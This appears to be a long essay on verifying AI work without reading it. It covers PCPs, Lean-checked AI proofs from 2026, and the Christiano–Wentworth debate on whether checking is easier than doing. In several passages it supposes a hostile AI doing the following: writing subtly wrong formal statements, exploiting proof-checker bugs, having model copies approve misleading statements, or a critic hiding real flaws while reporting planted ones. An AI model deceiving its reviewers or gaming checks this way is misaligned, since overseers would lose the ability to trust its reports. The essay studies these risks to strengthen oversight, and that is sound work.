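Unlike the PCP theorem, the security of SNARKs also depends on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether relying on such assumptions to check AI is prudent. They point to the AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under review when they wrote. They also point to a new algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's cryptography. The algorithm works if those results are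 correct, but being faster than exponential in theory doesn't make it fast enough to forge a proof.

### What the verifier still has to read

The PCP theorem limits how much of the proof the verifier reads, but the verifier may have to read the whole claim. If the claim is that a program gives a certain output, the verifier has to know exactly which program the proof is about, because changing one instruction can change the output. Guan and colleagues note that the verifier can read a program once and then check its results on many inputs, and that a long computation with a short description doesn't need this preparation.

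Babai and colleagues require the claim to be in an error-correcting code as well, so the verifier doesn't have to read all of it. Without the code, a prover could offer a correct proof of a slightly different theorem and the verifier wouldn't notice. They add that even mathematical claims can be long, because a fully formal statement has to include all the definitions it uses.

Ordinary contracts and programs do not have this kind of redundancy. In a contract of 50,000 words, one changed word can reverse who has to pay. A lawyer who reads 132 words at random, the same as the number of bits read in the linearity test above, misses the change 99.7% of the time.

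Encoding the contract would not help by itself, because an AI can encode a ruinous contract just as correctly as a good one, and the ruinous contract's table would pass the linearity test every time. The client also needs a formal statement of what makes a contract good, and a prover who can supply a certificate that this contract meets it. For a program, the statement might be that it never crashes, and the certificate might be a formal proof. Whether a contract protects the client's interests cannot be stated formally in this way, because it depends on human judgement.

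The PCP theorem therefore shows that users do not always have to trust what they have not read. When a claim is formal and has a certificate, a user can catch a false claim with a known probability while reading very little of the proof, even if its author is hostile and far more intelligent than the user. The check confirms the claim but not every unread bit, since a proof with a few wrong bits may still pass. Anything the claim leaves out remains unchecked, such as whether a program that never crashes also does what its user wants.

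## Having a machine check the proof

A user can also rely on a text without reading it if a computer checks all of it. In 2026, AI systems wrote mathematical proofs in formal languages, and some of the proofs were millions of lines long. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. No person has read most of those lines, so these proofs are the largest practical test so far of the argument that users must take the useful part of an output on trust.

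### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, as Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. In ordinary notation, the theorem that two even numbers have an even sum might look like this:

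- Definition: *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*.
- Statement: if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
- Proof: write *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*. Then *a* + *b* is the number that the definition asks for, because (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).

Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its *kernel*, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. If the proof gave *a* + *b* + 1 instead of *a* + *b*, the kernel would reject it. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whatever its length or author, so a formal proof is a certificate, though often a very long one.

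Users therefore don't have to read the proof, but they do have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Suppose the author changes the definition to "*n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k*". Every whole number now counts as even, so the theorem is trivial to prove and the user learns nothing about even numbers from it. The kernel accepts the proof anyway. An author could also cheat by adding the theorem as an axiom. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allow a proof to use only Lean's standard axioms, and software can confirm that it uses no others.

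A person has little to read when a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions in it, by more than 700 contributors, and human experts review them. Checking a statement takes much longer when Mathlib doesn't cover its subject. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that careless large-scale formalization would probably do lasting damage.

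Buzzard's post also contains a flawed statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Accidental mistakes often make a statement false, which is presumably why Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that its definitions are right. But an author who wanted to mislead the user would choose a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, like the altered definition of "even", and the existence of a proof doesn't rule out a mistake of that kind.

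The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found several in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. People usually guard against this by running the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each. By December there were 36 checkers. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. John D. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, thinks it is much more likely that someone has proved the wrong statement than that the proof assistant has accepted a false one.

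### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The release consisted of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). A research version of Claude found the proof and wrote the paper and the Lean code, and Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The Chinese technology press report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) adds that OpenAI released its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with a 30-page paper and 440,000 lines of Lean.

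A reader who wants to rely on Anthropic's theorem can skip nearly all of the 73,000 lines, but has to confirm that the formal statement is about the right objects. For example, the definition of the permanent must add all its products, because with minus signs on certain products it would be the determinant, which is easy to calculate. The definition of a circuit matters too. Computational Complexity explains that a circuit may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition allowed only one use, it would describe a weaker kind of procedure. Proving that a weaker procedure fails is easier, so Lean would accept the proof of a theorem that falls short of Valiant's conjecture.

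Anthropic said in its release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. A little over a day later, 新智元 reported that people had not yet compared the formal theorem with the one in the paper. The bound in OpenAI's paper applies both to circuits that compute the permanent exactly and to circuits that approximate it arbitrarily closely, but the Lean proof covers only the exact ones.

Aaronson considers such proofs far more certain than a mathematics journal normally requires. That is true of the individual steps, which human referees rarely check in full. But a referee would also ask whether the theorem proved is the one in the title, which Lean cannot check. The second proof reduces this doubt, because VP ≠ VNP would remain unproved only if two companies had each written a provable formal statement that fails to capture the conjecture.

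### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points with real part ½. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper.

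Volunteers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had confirmed:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors, and all obtained the same exported proof.
3. The volunteers made a file containing only that statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
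4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. They ran on the export because malicious code in the original files could not affect it there.

The comparison took only about a day because people had settled the formal statement long before the proof existed. The statement comes from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the specification for their own proof, so a program could compare the proof with the specification. This is the safest arrangement with an untrusted prover, and it is available whenever the user knows in advance exactly what they want proved.

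The certificate covers only the statement that was checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the released proof as a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The volunteers' joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis.

Few users could have repeated these checks alone. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A user without such a machine can rely on the agreement of many strangers who have one, without trusting the AI or the company that built it.

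### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For the two October refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), people had to compare the statements themselves. Szeider published his note on October 27, the day after OpenAI's announcement. He also read OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the exponent in the running time that Lean checked has (log log *n*)² where the paper's has log log *n*.

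Either bound refutes ETH. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the weaker bound improves on trying every assignment only above 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ variables, compared with 65,536 for the paper's bound. A theorist who needs only the fact that ETH is false can rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who quotes the faster running time is relying on the paper.

Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that no machine can check that the two match, and as saying that it kept the file containing the formal statement short so that a reader could. Copies of the same model are a weak check because, as Maier notes, they tend to share blind spots when they review text. If the model were hostile, its copies might well approve a misleading statement on purpose. A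 volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed on October 26 that both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. On November 6 Toledo reported formal proofs, written by Claude agents, that close this gap for both companies. Toledo acknowledges that someone still has to judge whether the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook definition.

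### Papers without a matching formal proof

The largest release was OpenAI's, on October 6, and most of it came without a formal proof. Buzzard counts 722 papers, of which about 45% had some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a user who saw that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

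For the remaining 400 or so papers, people have to follow the argument themselves. OpenAI soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof assistant catches. The true error rate could be higher than three in 400, since that count includes only errors found in the first five weeks. On a mathematicians' social network, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a comment that described most of the papers as hard to read even for experts. Even careful readers can take a long time to find a mistake. Novaknown recalls that László Babai's famous algorithm for graph isomorphism stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

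AI models can speed up this kind of reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, and that within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models wrote to Vakil about problems in it. An expert can usually confirm a reported error, but the proof could still have been wrong if the models had found none.

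A paper may contain errors even if Lean has checked its main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The wrong proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but *p*(0) = 1. The right factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither is negative when *x* ≥ −1. Asked to translate the wrong proof into Lean, the chatbot wrote a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

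Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version needs five and proves its bound differently. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper relies on a step that Lean never checked.

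They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, because working out what an ambiguous text means can be harder than any computable problem. This does not rule out faithful translations of particular texts. A person can still compare one short theorem with its formal version, as Szeider did in a day.

### Verified software

Proof assistants can also confirm that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, a claim that may have no short certificate. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating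 system, took 20 person-years.

The comparison makes the new proofs look somewhat stronger than they are. The seL4 proof shows that the code behaves as a detailed specification requires, while the new proofs cover narrower properties. For example, one shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error when run as a single thread, on any input up to a set size. This covers far more inputs than anyone could test. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or several threads running at once, and it doesn't show that the library's results are right.

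John Wentworth objects that writing a specification can be as hard as writing the code. How true this is depends on the property being specified. "Never reads or writes memory it shouldn't" means much the same for every program, so people can write that specification once and reuse it. Sorting a list also has a short specification, which requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. It is still easy to get wrong, because without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A specification for a web browser would have to cover how every page should look and respond, and might well be as long as the code.

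The objection is strongest when the hard part of the task is knowing what to ask for. John D. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software had been formally verified to work if two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but aircraft that predictable would have little need for it. A better specification would have to describe wind, turns and faulty sensors, and an engineer who could do that completely would have already solved much of the problem. An AI could draft the specification, but the user would have to check the draft because a proof assistant can't.

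Famous conjectures are unusually well suited to proof assistants, because mathematicians agreed on the exact statements long before anyone could prove them. The proofs of 2026 refute the general form of the argument, because users who could not have produced these proofs have confirmed theorems with them without reading most of the text or trusting its author.

### Understanding the result

However, many mathematicians wanted these proofs to help them understand the problems. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it. Mathematicians value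 a proof partly because its ideas help them with other problems.

The Riemann proof, released two months later, is an extreme example. Torres reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how far people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. The volunteers' checks confirm that the hypothesis is true but don't show why. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years.

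## Judging whether a task with no formal test is easier to check than to do

A proof assistant needs a formal statement, and most of the work people want from AI doesn't have one. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a research idea promising or a river plan wise, so a person has to judge it. In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, debated whether judging such work is easier than doing it. If it is, users can often confirm informal work they could not have produced, and premise 3 is wrong about much more than factors and proofs.

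### The dispute of 2022 and its sequel

In the spring of 2022, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just good enough to do alignment research. It could produce hundreds of ideas, and people would only have to pick out the good ones, which Leike considered much easier than coming up with them. John Wentworth objected that an AI optimized to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also learn to fool the reviewer. In early June, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* claimed that people could not check any output powerful enough to save the world.

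Christiano (2022) replied on June 19 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Leike (2022) gave the fullest defence of that view on December 5, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Wentworth argued the opposite the same month, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*.

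In 2024 Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this question. He said Christiano thinks verifying is generally easy and therefore expects people to be able to hand alignment work over to AI. Commenters objected that Christiano claims only that verifying is easier than doing. A buyer can find faults in a chair far more easily than build one, yet still miss the fault that makes their neck sore after a month. Wentworth answered that "easier" is not enough, because people cannot safely leave the work of aligning an AI to someone else if their survival depends on even one property of it that they can't check.

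Both sides can be right. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know whether checking the result takes less work than doing the task. Before relying on the result, they need to know whether the check catches the flaws that matter, however easy the check is.

### Everyday cases of easy checking

Asked for examples, Christiano offered these:

- **Papers.** A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one.
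- **Software.** A customer can tell that a programmer has done a good job more easily than they could write the program.
- **Physical theories.** Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is much easier than inventing it.
- **Hardware.** Finding out whether a GPU or a quantum computer works is much easier than building one.

Most of these checks use more than the output itself. Christiano says that judging a machine-learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, such as the code or an independent replication. The software customer can run the program, ask for explanations and demand good tests. Christiano calls the hardware case "completely clear" if the judge can experiment on the machine, but only "almost certainly true" if the judge has just the design and the manufacturing process. Leike has a similar doubt about code that might contain an attack.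 Nobody can safely run such code to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Leike's examples include sport, where spectators who play badly can see who is winning, and smartphones, which buyers can compare even though they couldn't make one. Nutritional supplements are a counterexample, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in the pills, and many products don't contain what their labels claim.

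The only figures in Leike's case come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had two committees review some of the same papers. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions, but they would have agreed on 62.5% if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers (¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾), so this is weaker evidence than it looks. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement also means that each committee rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted. The reviews therefore carried some information and took about a hundredth of the time needed to write the papers. However, agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right, because two committees can make the same mistake.

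### Knowing what to look for

Wentworth mainly replies to the everyday cases that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, so a judge needs much of the same expertise as the author. One commenter doubted this, since a person with no hacking skill can still see whether a particular hack works. But a good programmer also cares whether other people can later understand and change the code, which a novice wouldn't think to ask about.

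Wentworth's favourite example is the portable air conditioner. A single-hose model blows its waste heat out of the window together with air from the room, and warm outside air leaks in to replace that air. Someone standing in front of the machine feels cold air and is satisfied. Wentworth believes that most household goods have flaws like this, which buyers don't notice and makers therefore have no reason to fix. Wentworth and Christiano argued at length about how bad the single-hose design is, which is some evidence that this is hard to check. But the buyer does get a cooler room, and nobody suggests that they would have done better by building an air conditioner themselves.

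Learning what to look for can also take most of the effort. In a discussion of Leike's proposal, Christiano remarked that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. A commenter replied with the example of AES, a standard method of encryption. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a good cipher must resist, and the commenter guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. Christiano is probably right if the comparison leaves out the effort of discovering the attacks. But a user checking an AI's work in a new field has to start before anyone has worked out what can go wrong.

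Wentworth also argues that the examples of easily checked tasks are a biased sample. People notice, trade and outsource the tasks whose results they can judge, so those tasks come to mind first. The intuition from complexity theory has the same flaw, because the claim that checking is easier than finding in NP applies only "among problems for which verification is easy".

This objection weakens the inference from a list of examples to "virtually every domain". It matters much less to a user choosing what to ask an AI for, because that user can likewise select only tasks whose results they can judge.

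For some tasks, nobody can say what the check should test. In 2024, Wentworth gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best fits the buyer's own long-term values. This is not a question in NP, because nobody knows how to write those values as a formula. An AI could offer a proof that a certain refrigerator is best, but the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what they value.

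A commenter replied that complexity theory is irrelevant here. You can count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work, though this may be hopelessly slow. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the best refrigerator. If the buyer had a formula that quickly scored each model, a computer could easily score them all and pick the highest. The task lacks a definition of "best", and more computing time would not supply one. Certificates, interactive proofs and proof assistants all start from an exact claim, so they can't help until someone provides that definition.

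### Halting programs and the right to send work back

Wentworth's shortest argument that checking can be harder than doing is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, but no general method can determine whether a given program halts. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, runs forever if H outputs "it halts", and stops at once if H outputs "it runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

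Christiano compared asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a twelve-inch pile without measuring anything. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer doesn't have to judge it, because they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Whether it halts depends on whether those axioms are consistent, so Christiano would just say "try again".

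The customer replaces "halts" with a stricter property that they can confirm. For example, a program with no loops or recursion must stop. But the customer then also rejects good work, since most useful programs contain loops. Other commenters suggested a way to reject less of it, which is to demand a proof along with the program and send both back if the proof is too hard to follow. The author often has such evidence already. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows that the result is the product of exactly two primes. A customer who receives only the result would have to factor it to confirm this, but the author can supply the primes.

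Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful work doesn't protect against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems obviously right and isn't. A careful reviewer who finds code hard to follow asks for an explanation or a simpler version, but this doesn't catch mistakes the reviewer overlooks in code that is easy to follow.

### Flaws that are easy to confirm once someone points them out

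On deception, Christiano replies that even a well-hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He accepts that checking a program for security holes is much harder than writing a secure program, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one hole while the defender has to watch the whole program. But someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in, and the user doesn't need to follow their reasoning. So one AI could search another's work for flaws, and people would only have to confirm what it found. Christiano said he would be much more impressed by a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has described it.

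A critic replied that this never shows that no flaws remain, because once the AI stops reporting problems, the user's only evidence that none are left is the lack of further reports.

A critic's failure to find flaws is useful evidence if the user knows how often the critic finds flaws that are there. Leike describes measuring this by deliberately damaging some outputs and seeing how many of the changes the evaluators catch. Suppose one program in five has a serious flaw, and a critic that never raises false alarms finds 90% of planted flaws. Out of 100 programs, the critic would pass 80 sound ones and 2 flawed ones, so a pass lowers the chance that a program is flawed from 20% to about 2.4%. This calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A hostile author would choose flaws that the critic misses, and a hostile critic could report the planted flaws and conceal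 the real ones.

How much a missed flaw matters depends on whether the author needs to get flawed work past the reviewer once or many times. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would agree to review if a missed error meant death. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. He conceded that people catch fraud only some of the time, but thought that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough to make delegation work. If a reviewer catches each attempt half the time, an employee who cheats ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught, so an employer who fires cheats would soon fire this one. But an author who needs to cheat successfully only once has a 50% chance of doing so on the first attempt.

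### Old cases tested against both sides

Both sides appeal to past failures of checking. One commenter cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong. Kempe had swapped the colours in two parts of a map at the same time, and although each swap is harmless alone, the two can interfere. Kempe was honest, the subject was mathematics, and readers had the whole argument in front of them, so the case is strong evidence that experts can miss a subtle error for years. It also supports Christiano's point, because Heawood's objection settled the matter once he made it. Kempe's argument still had value, since it proves that five colours are enough.

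The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write innocent-looking C code that secretly does something harmful. Christiano looked at some results and found that laypeople could recognize the attack quickly once someone had explained it. It is less clear whether reviewers would have caught it unaided. In a later discussion, one commenter recalled that decent engineers with ordinary testing tools catch almost all the entries, while another could not tell what the winning code from 2008 was doing. Neither had measured how often reviewers catch the entries. The contest also makes review unusually easy, since the programs are short and everyone knows that each contains a trick.

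Two episodes involving the US National Security Agency (NSA) are closer to real life. In the 1970s the NSA altered the tables of numbers in an encryption standard called DES. Outsiders learned that the change had made DES resistant to a certain kind of attack only when they discovered the attack themselves. The agency also had a hand in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose built-in bias took more than five years to come to light. For years, experts who could read every line of both designs could not be sure that the agency had strengthened DES and weakened Dual_EC_DRBG. This is better evidence for Wentworth than the contest is for Christiano, because the experts had to judge a better-informed author whose motives they didn't know.

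Wentworth also cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable. This suggests that ordinary people can fail to see the hole in one lawyer's case even after another lawyer points it out. A commenter replied that the court may not have made clear what the jury has to decide, or that jurors may understand this but decide on other grounds. The example also supports Wentworth's point only if juries are unreliable at judging the arguments they heard, not just at establishing the facts of the crime. Nobody in the discussion offered data on any of this, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

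Wentworth also warned that it means little that few tricks nobody can recognize have come to light, because people would mostly not know about them even if they were common. Christiano answered that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm, so researchers can look for ones that take one, ten or a hundred hours. They can do this in fields such as computer security, where a successful attack eventually proves who was right.

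### Work selected for looking right

In most of the everyday cases the author was trying to do the job well, but Wentworth's original objection to Leike concerned an author under pressure to please the reviewer. A commenter illustrated the objection with invented figures. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are right, then a system that picks at random among those that look good has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a right one. In terms of free bits, the reviewer's approval leaves 200 bits undetermined, and something else has to set 100 of them correctly.

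Christiano replied that the same count would imply that human authors' persuasive work is usually wrong, when it is often right, because people do not pick at random among persuasive documents. He thought that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that in a long review, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, doing good work soon becomes the easier way to pass. How soon depends on the kind of work. Wentworth thought human work does better because people can also trust the process behind it. Authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can often show colleagues their thinking.

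This distinction is central to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Suppose a detective hears a long, consistent alibi from a suspect. The detective believes it partly because of its content and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligent suspect. Similarly, a manager's review of an employee's code catches innocent mistakes but might miss deliberate ones, so it is adequate only if the manager also has reason to think the employee is honest.

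This also answers Leike's argument that if people can't judge alignment proposals, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone either, so the field would be in trouble with or without AI. Readers of a human's proposal can usually assume that its author wasn't trying to trick them. They may not have that assurance with an AI, and would then have to judge the proposal by its text alone.

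### Handing alignment research to AI

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its results:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves or it doesn't | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
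| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a safety strategy would work on a much smarter AI |

Humans have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one in conceptual fields, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Researchers could then run many automated experiments to find out which methods of judging conceptual work succeed. For example, they could test whether physicists who don't know string theory can get correct results in it from an AI that does.

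AI has already done well at the first kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks measure. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. For deception, the best method also worked in a separate behavioural test and on a model 4.5 times as large. This is progress on what the tests measure, but we can't tell from any score whether a model that deceives less on tests would be honest when it had something to gain.

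Normal science needs some conceptual judgement too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. Probably one experiment measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, and the researchers assumed that this was the same as reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation if an AI suggested it. The commenter agreed that people can usually confirm a missing idea once an AI supplies it, but said that they can't confirm an AI's assurance that nothing is missing.

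*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two properties of tasks that people in the 2022 dispute often confused. A task is *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if human judgement of it is also systematically wrong. The lack of a formal test is therefore not enough reason by itself to distrust a check.

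Bowkis and colleagues think that whether the next AI is safe is hard to check, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, when testing a model, it might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model.

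Combining many results is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they are wrong only when an assumption they all share is false, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer could correctly judge how likely each paper is to be wrong and still be far too confident that the AI is safe, by treating the errors as independent when they aren't.

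Other sciences survive such mistakes because experience corrects them. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the error. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". That works as long as each model's failures are visible and people can recover from them. Even Christiano expects that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions about AI, because they won't learn the right answer from experience in time.

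### Questions to ask about a particular task

People disagree mostly because they have different tasks in mind. A user can judge whether a task is easier to check than to do by asking the questions below. The answers are for a new GPU and the twenty-year river plan, each produced by someone trying to do the job well.

| Question | New GPU | River plan |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user say beforehand what would count as failure? | Yes: wrong results, low speed, high power use | Only in part: a burst dam, but not every way of leaving people worse off |
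| Would a trial reveal failure before it does serious harm? | Yes, on a test bench | Only for small pieces, such as one restored wetland |
| Can the user reject everything doubtful and still get something useful? | Yes, another chip or a simpler design | Perhaps, but the most valuable ideas may be the doubtful ones |
| Can someone who finds a flaw demonstrate it? | Yes, by running a calculation that comes out wrong | Yes for an error in the load on a dam, no for a doubtful forecast of water demand |
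| Can the user afford to miss one? | Usually, since the maker can replace the chip | Not if the flaw is in a dam above a town |

The GPU is also hard to check if its designer is hostile. A chip can pass every test and still contain a circuit that responds only to a secret input. Testing will miss the circuit unless someone happens to try that input. The user would then need a way to inspect the circuits or some reason to trust the process that produced them.

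## Using a few human judgements to check a large piece of work

Informal work often rests on many small judgements. A contract of 50,000 words has perhaps 1,000 clauses. A lawyer can judge each clause in a few minutes, but judging them all may cost more than the client can afford. The client wants the lawyer to catch a bad contract by judging only a few clauses, as the verifier of a PCP catches a false claim by reading only a few bits. Theorists have worked out when a few judgements are enough.

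### Human judgement as an oracle

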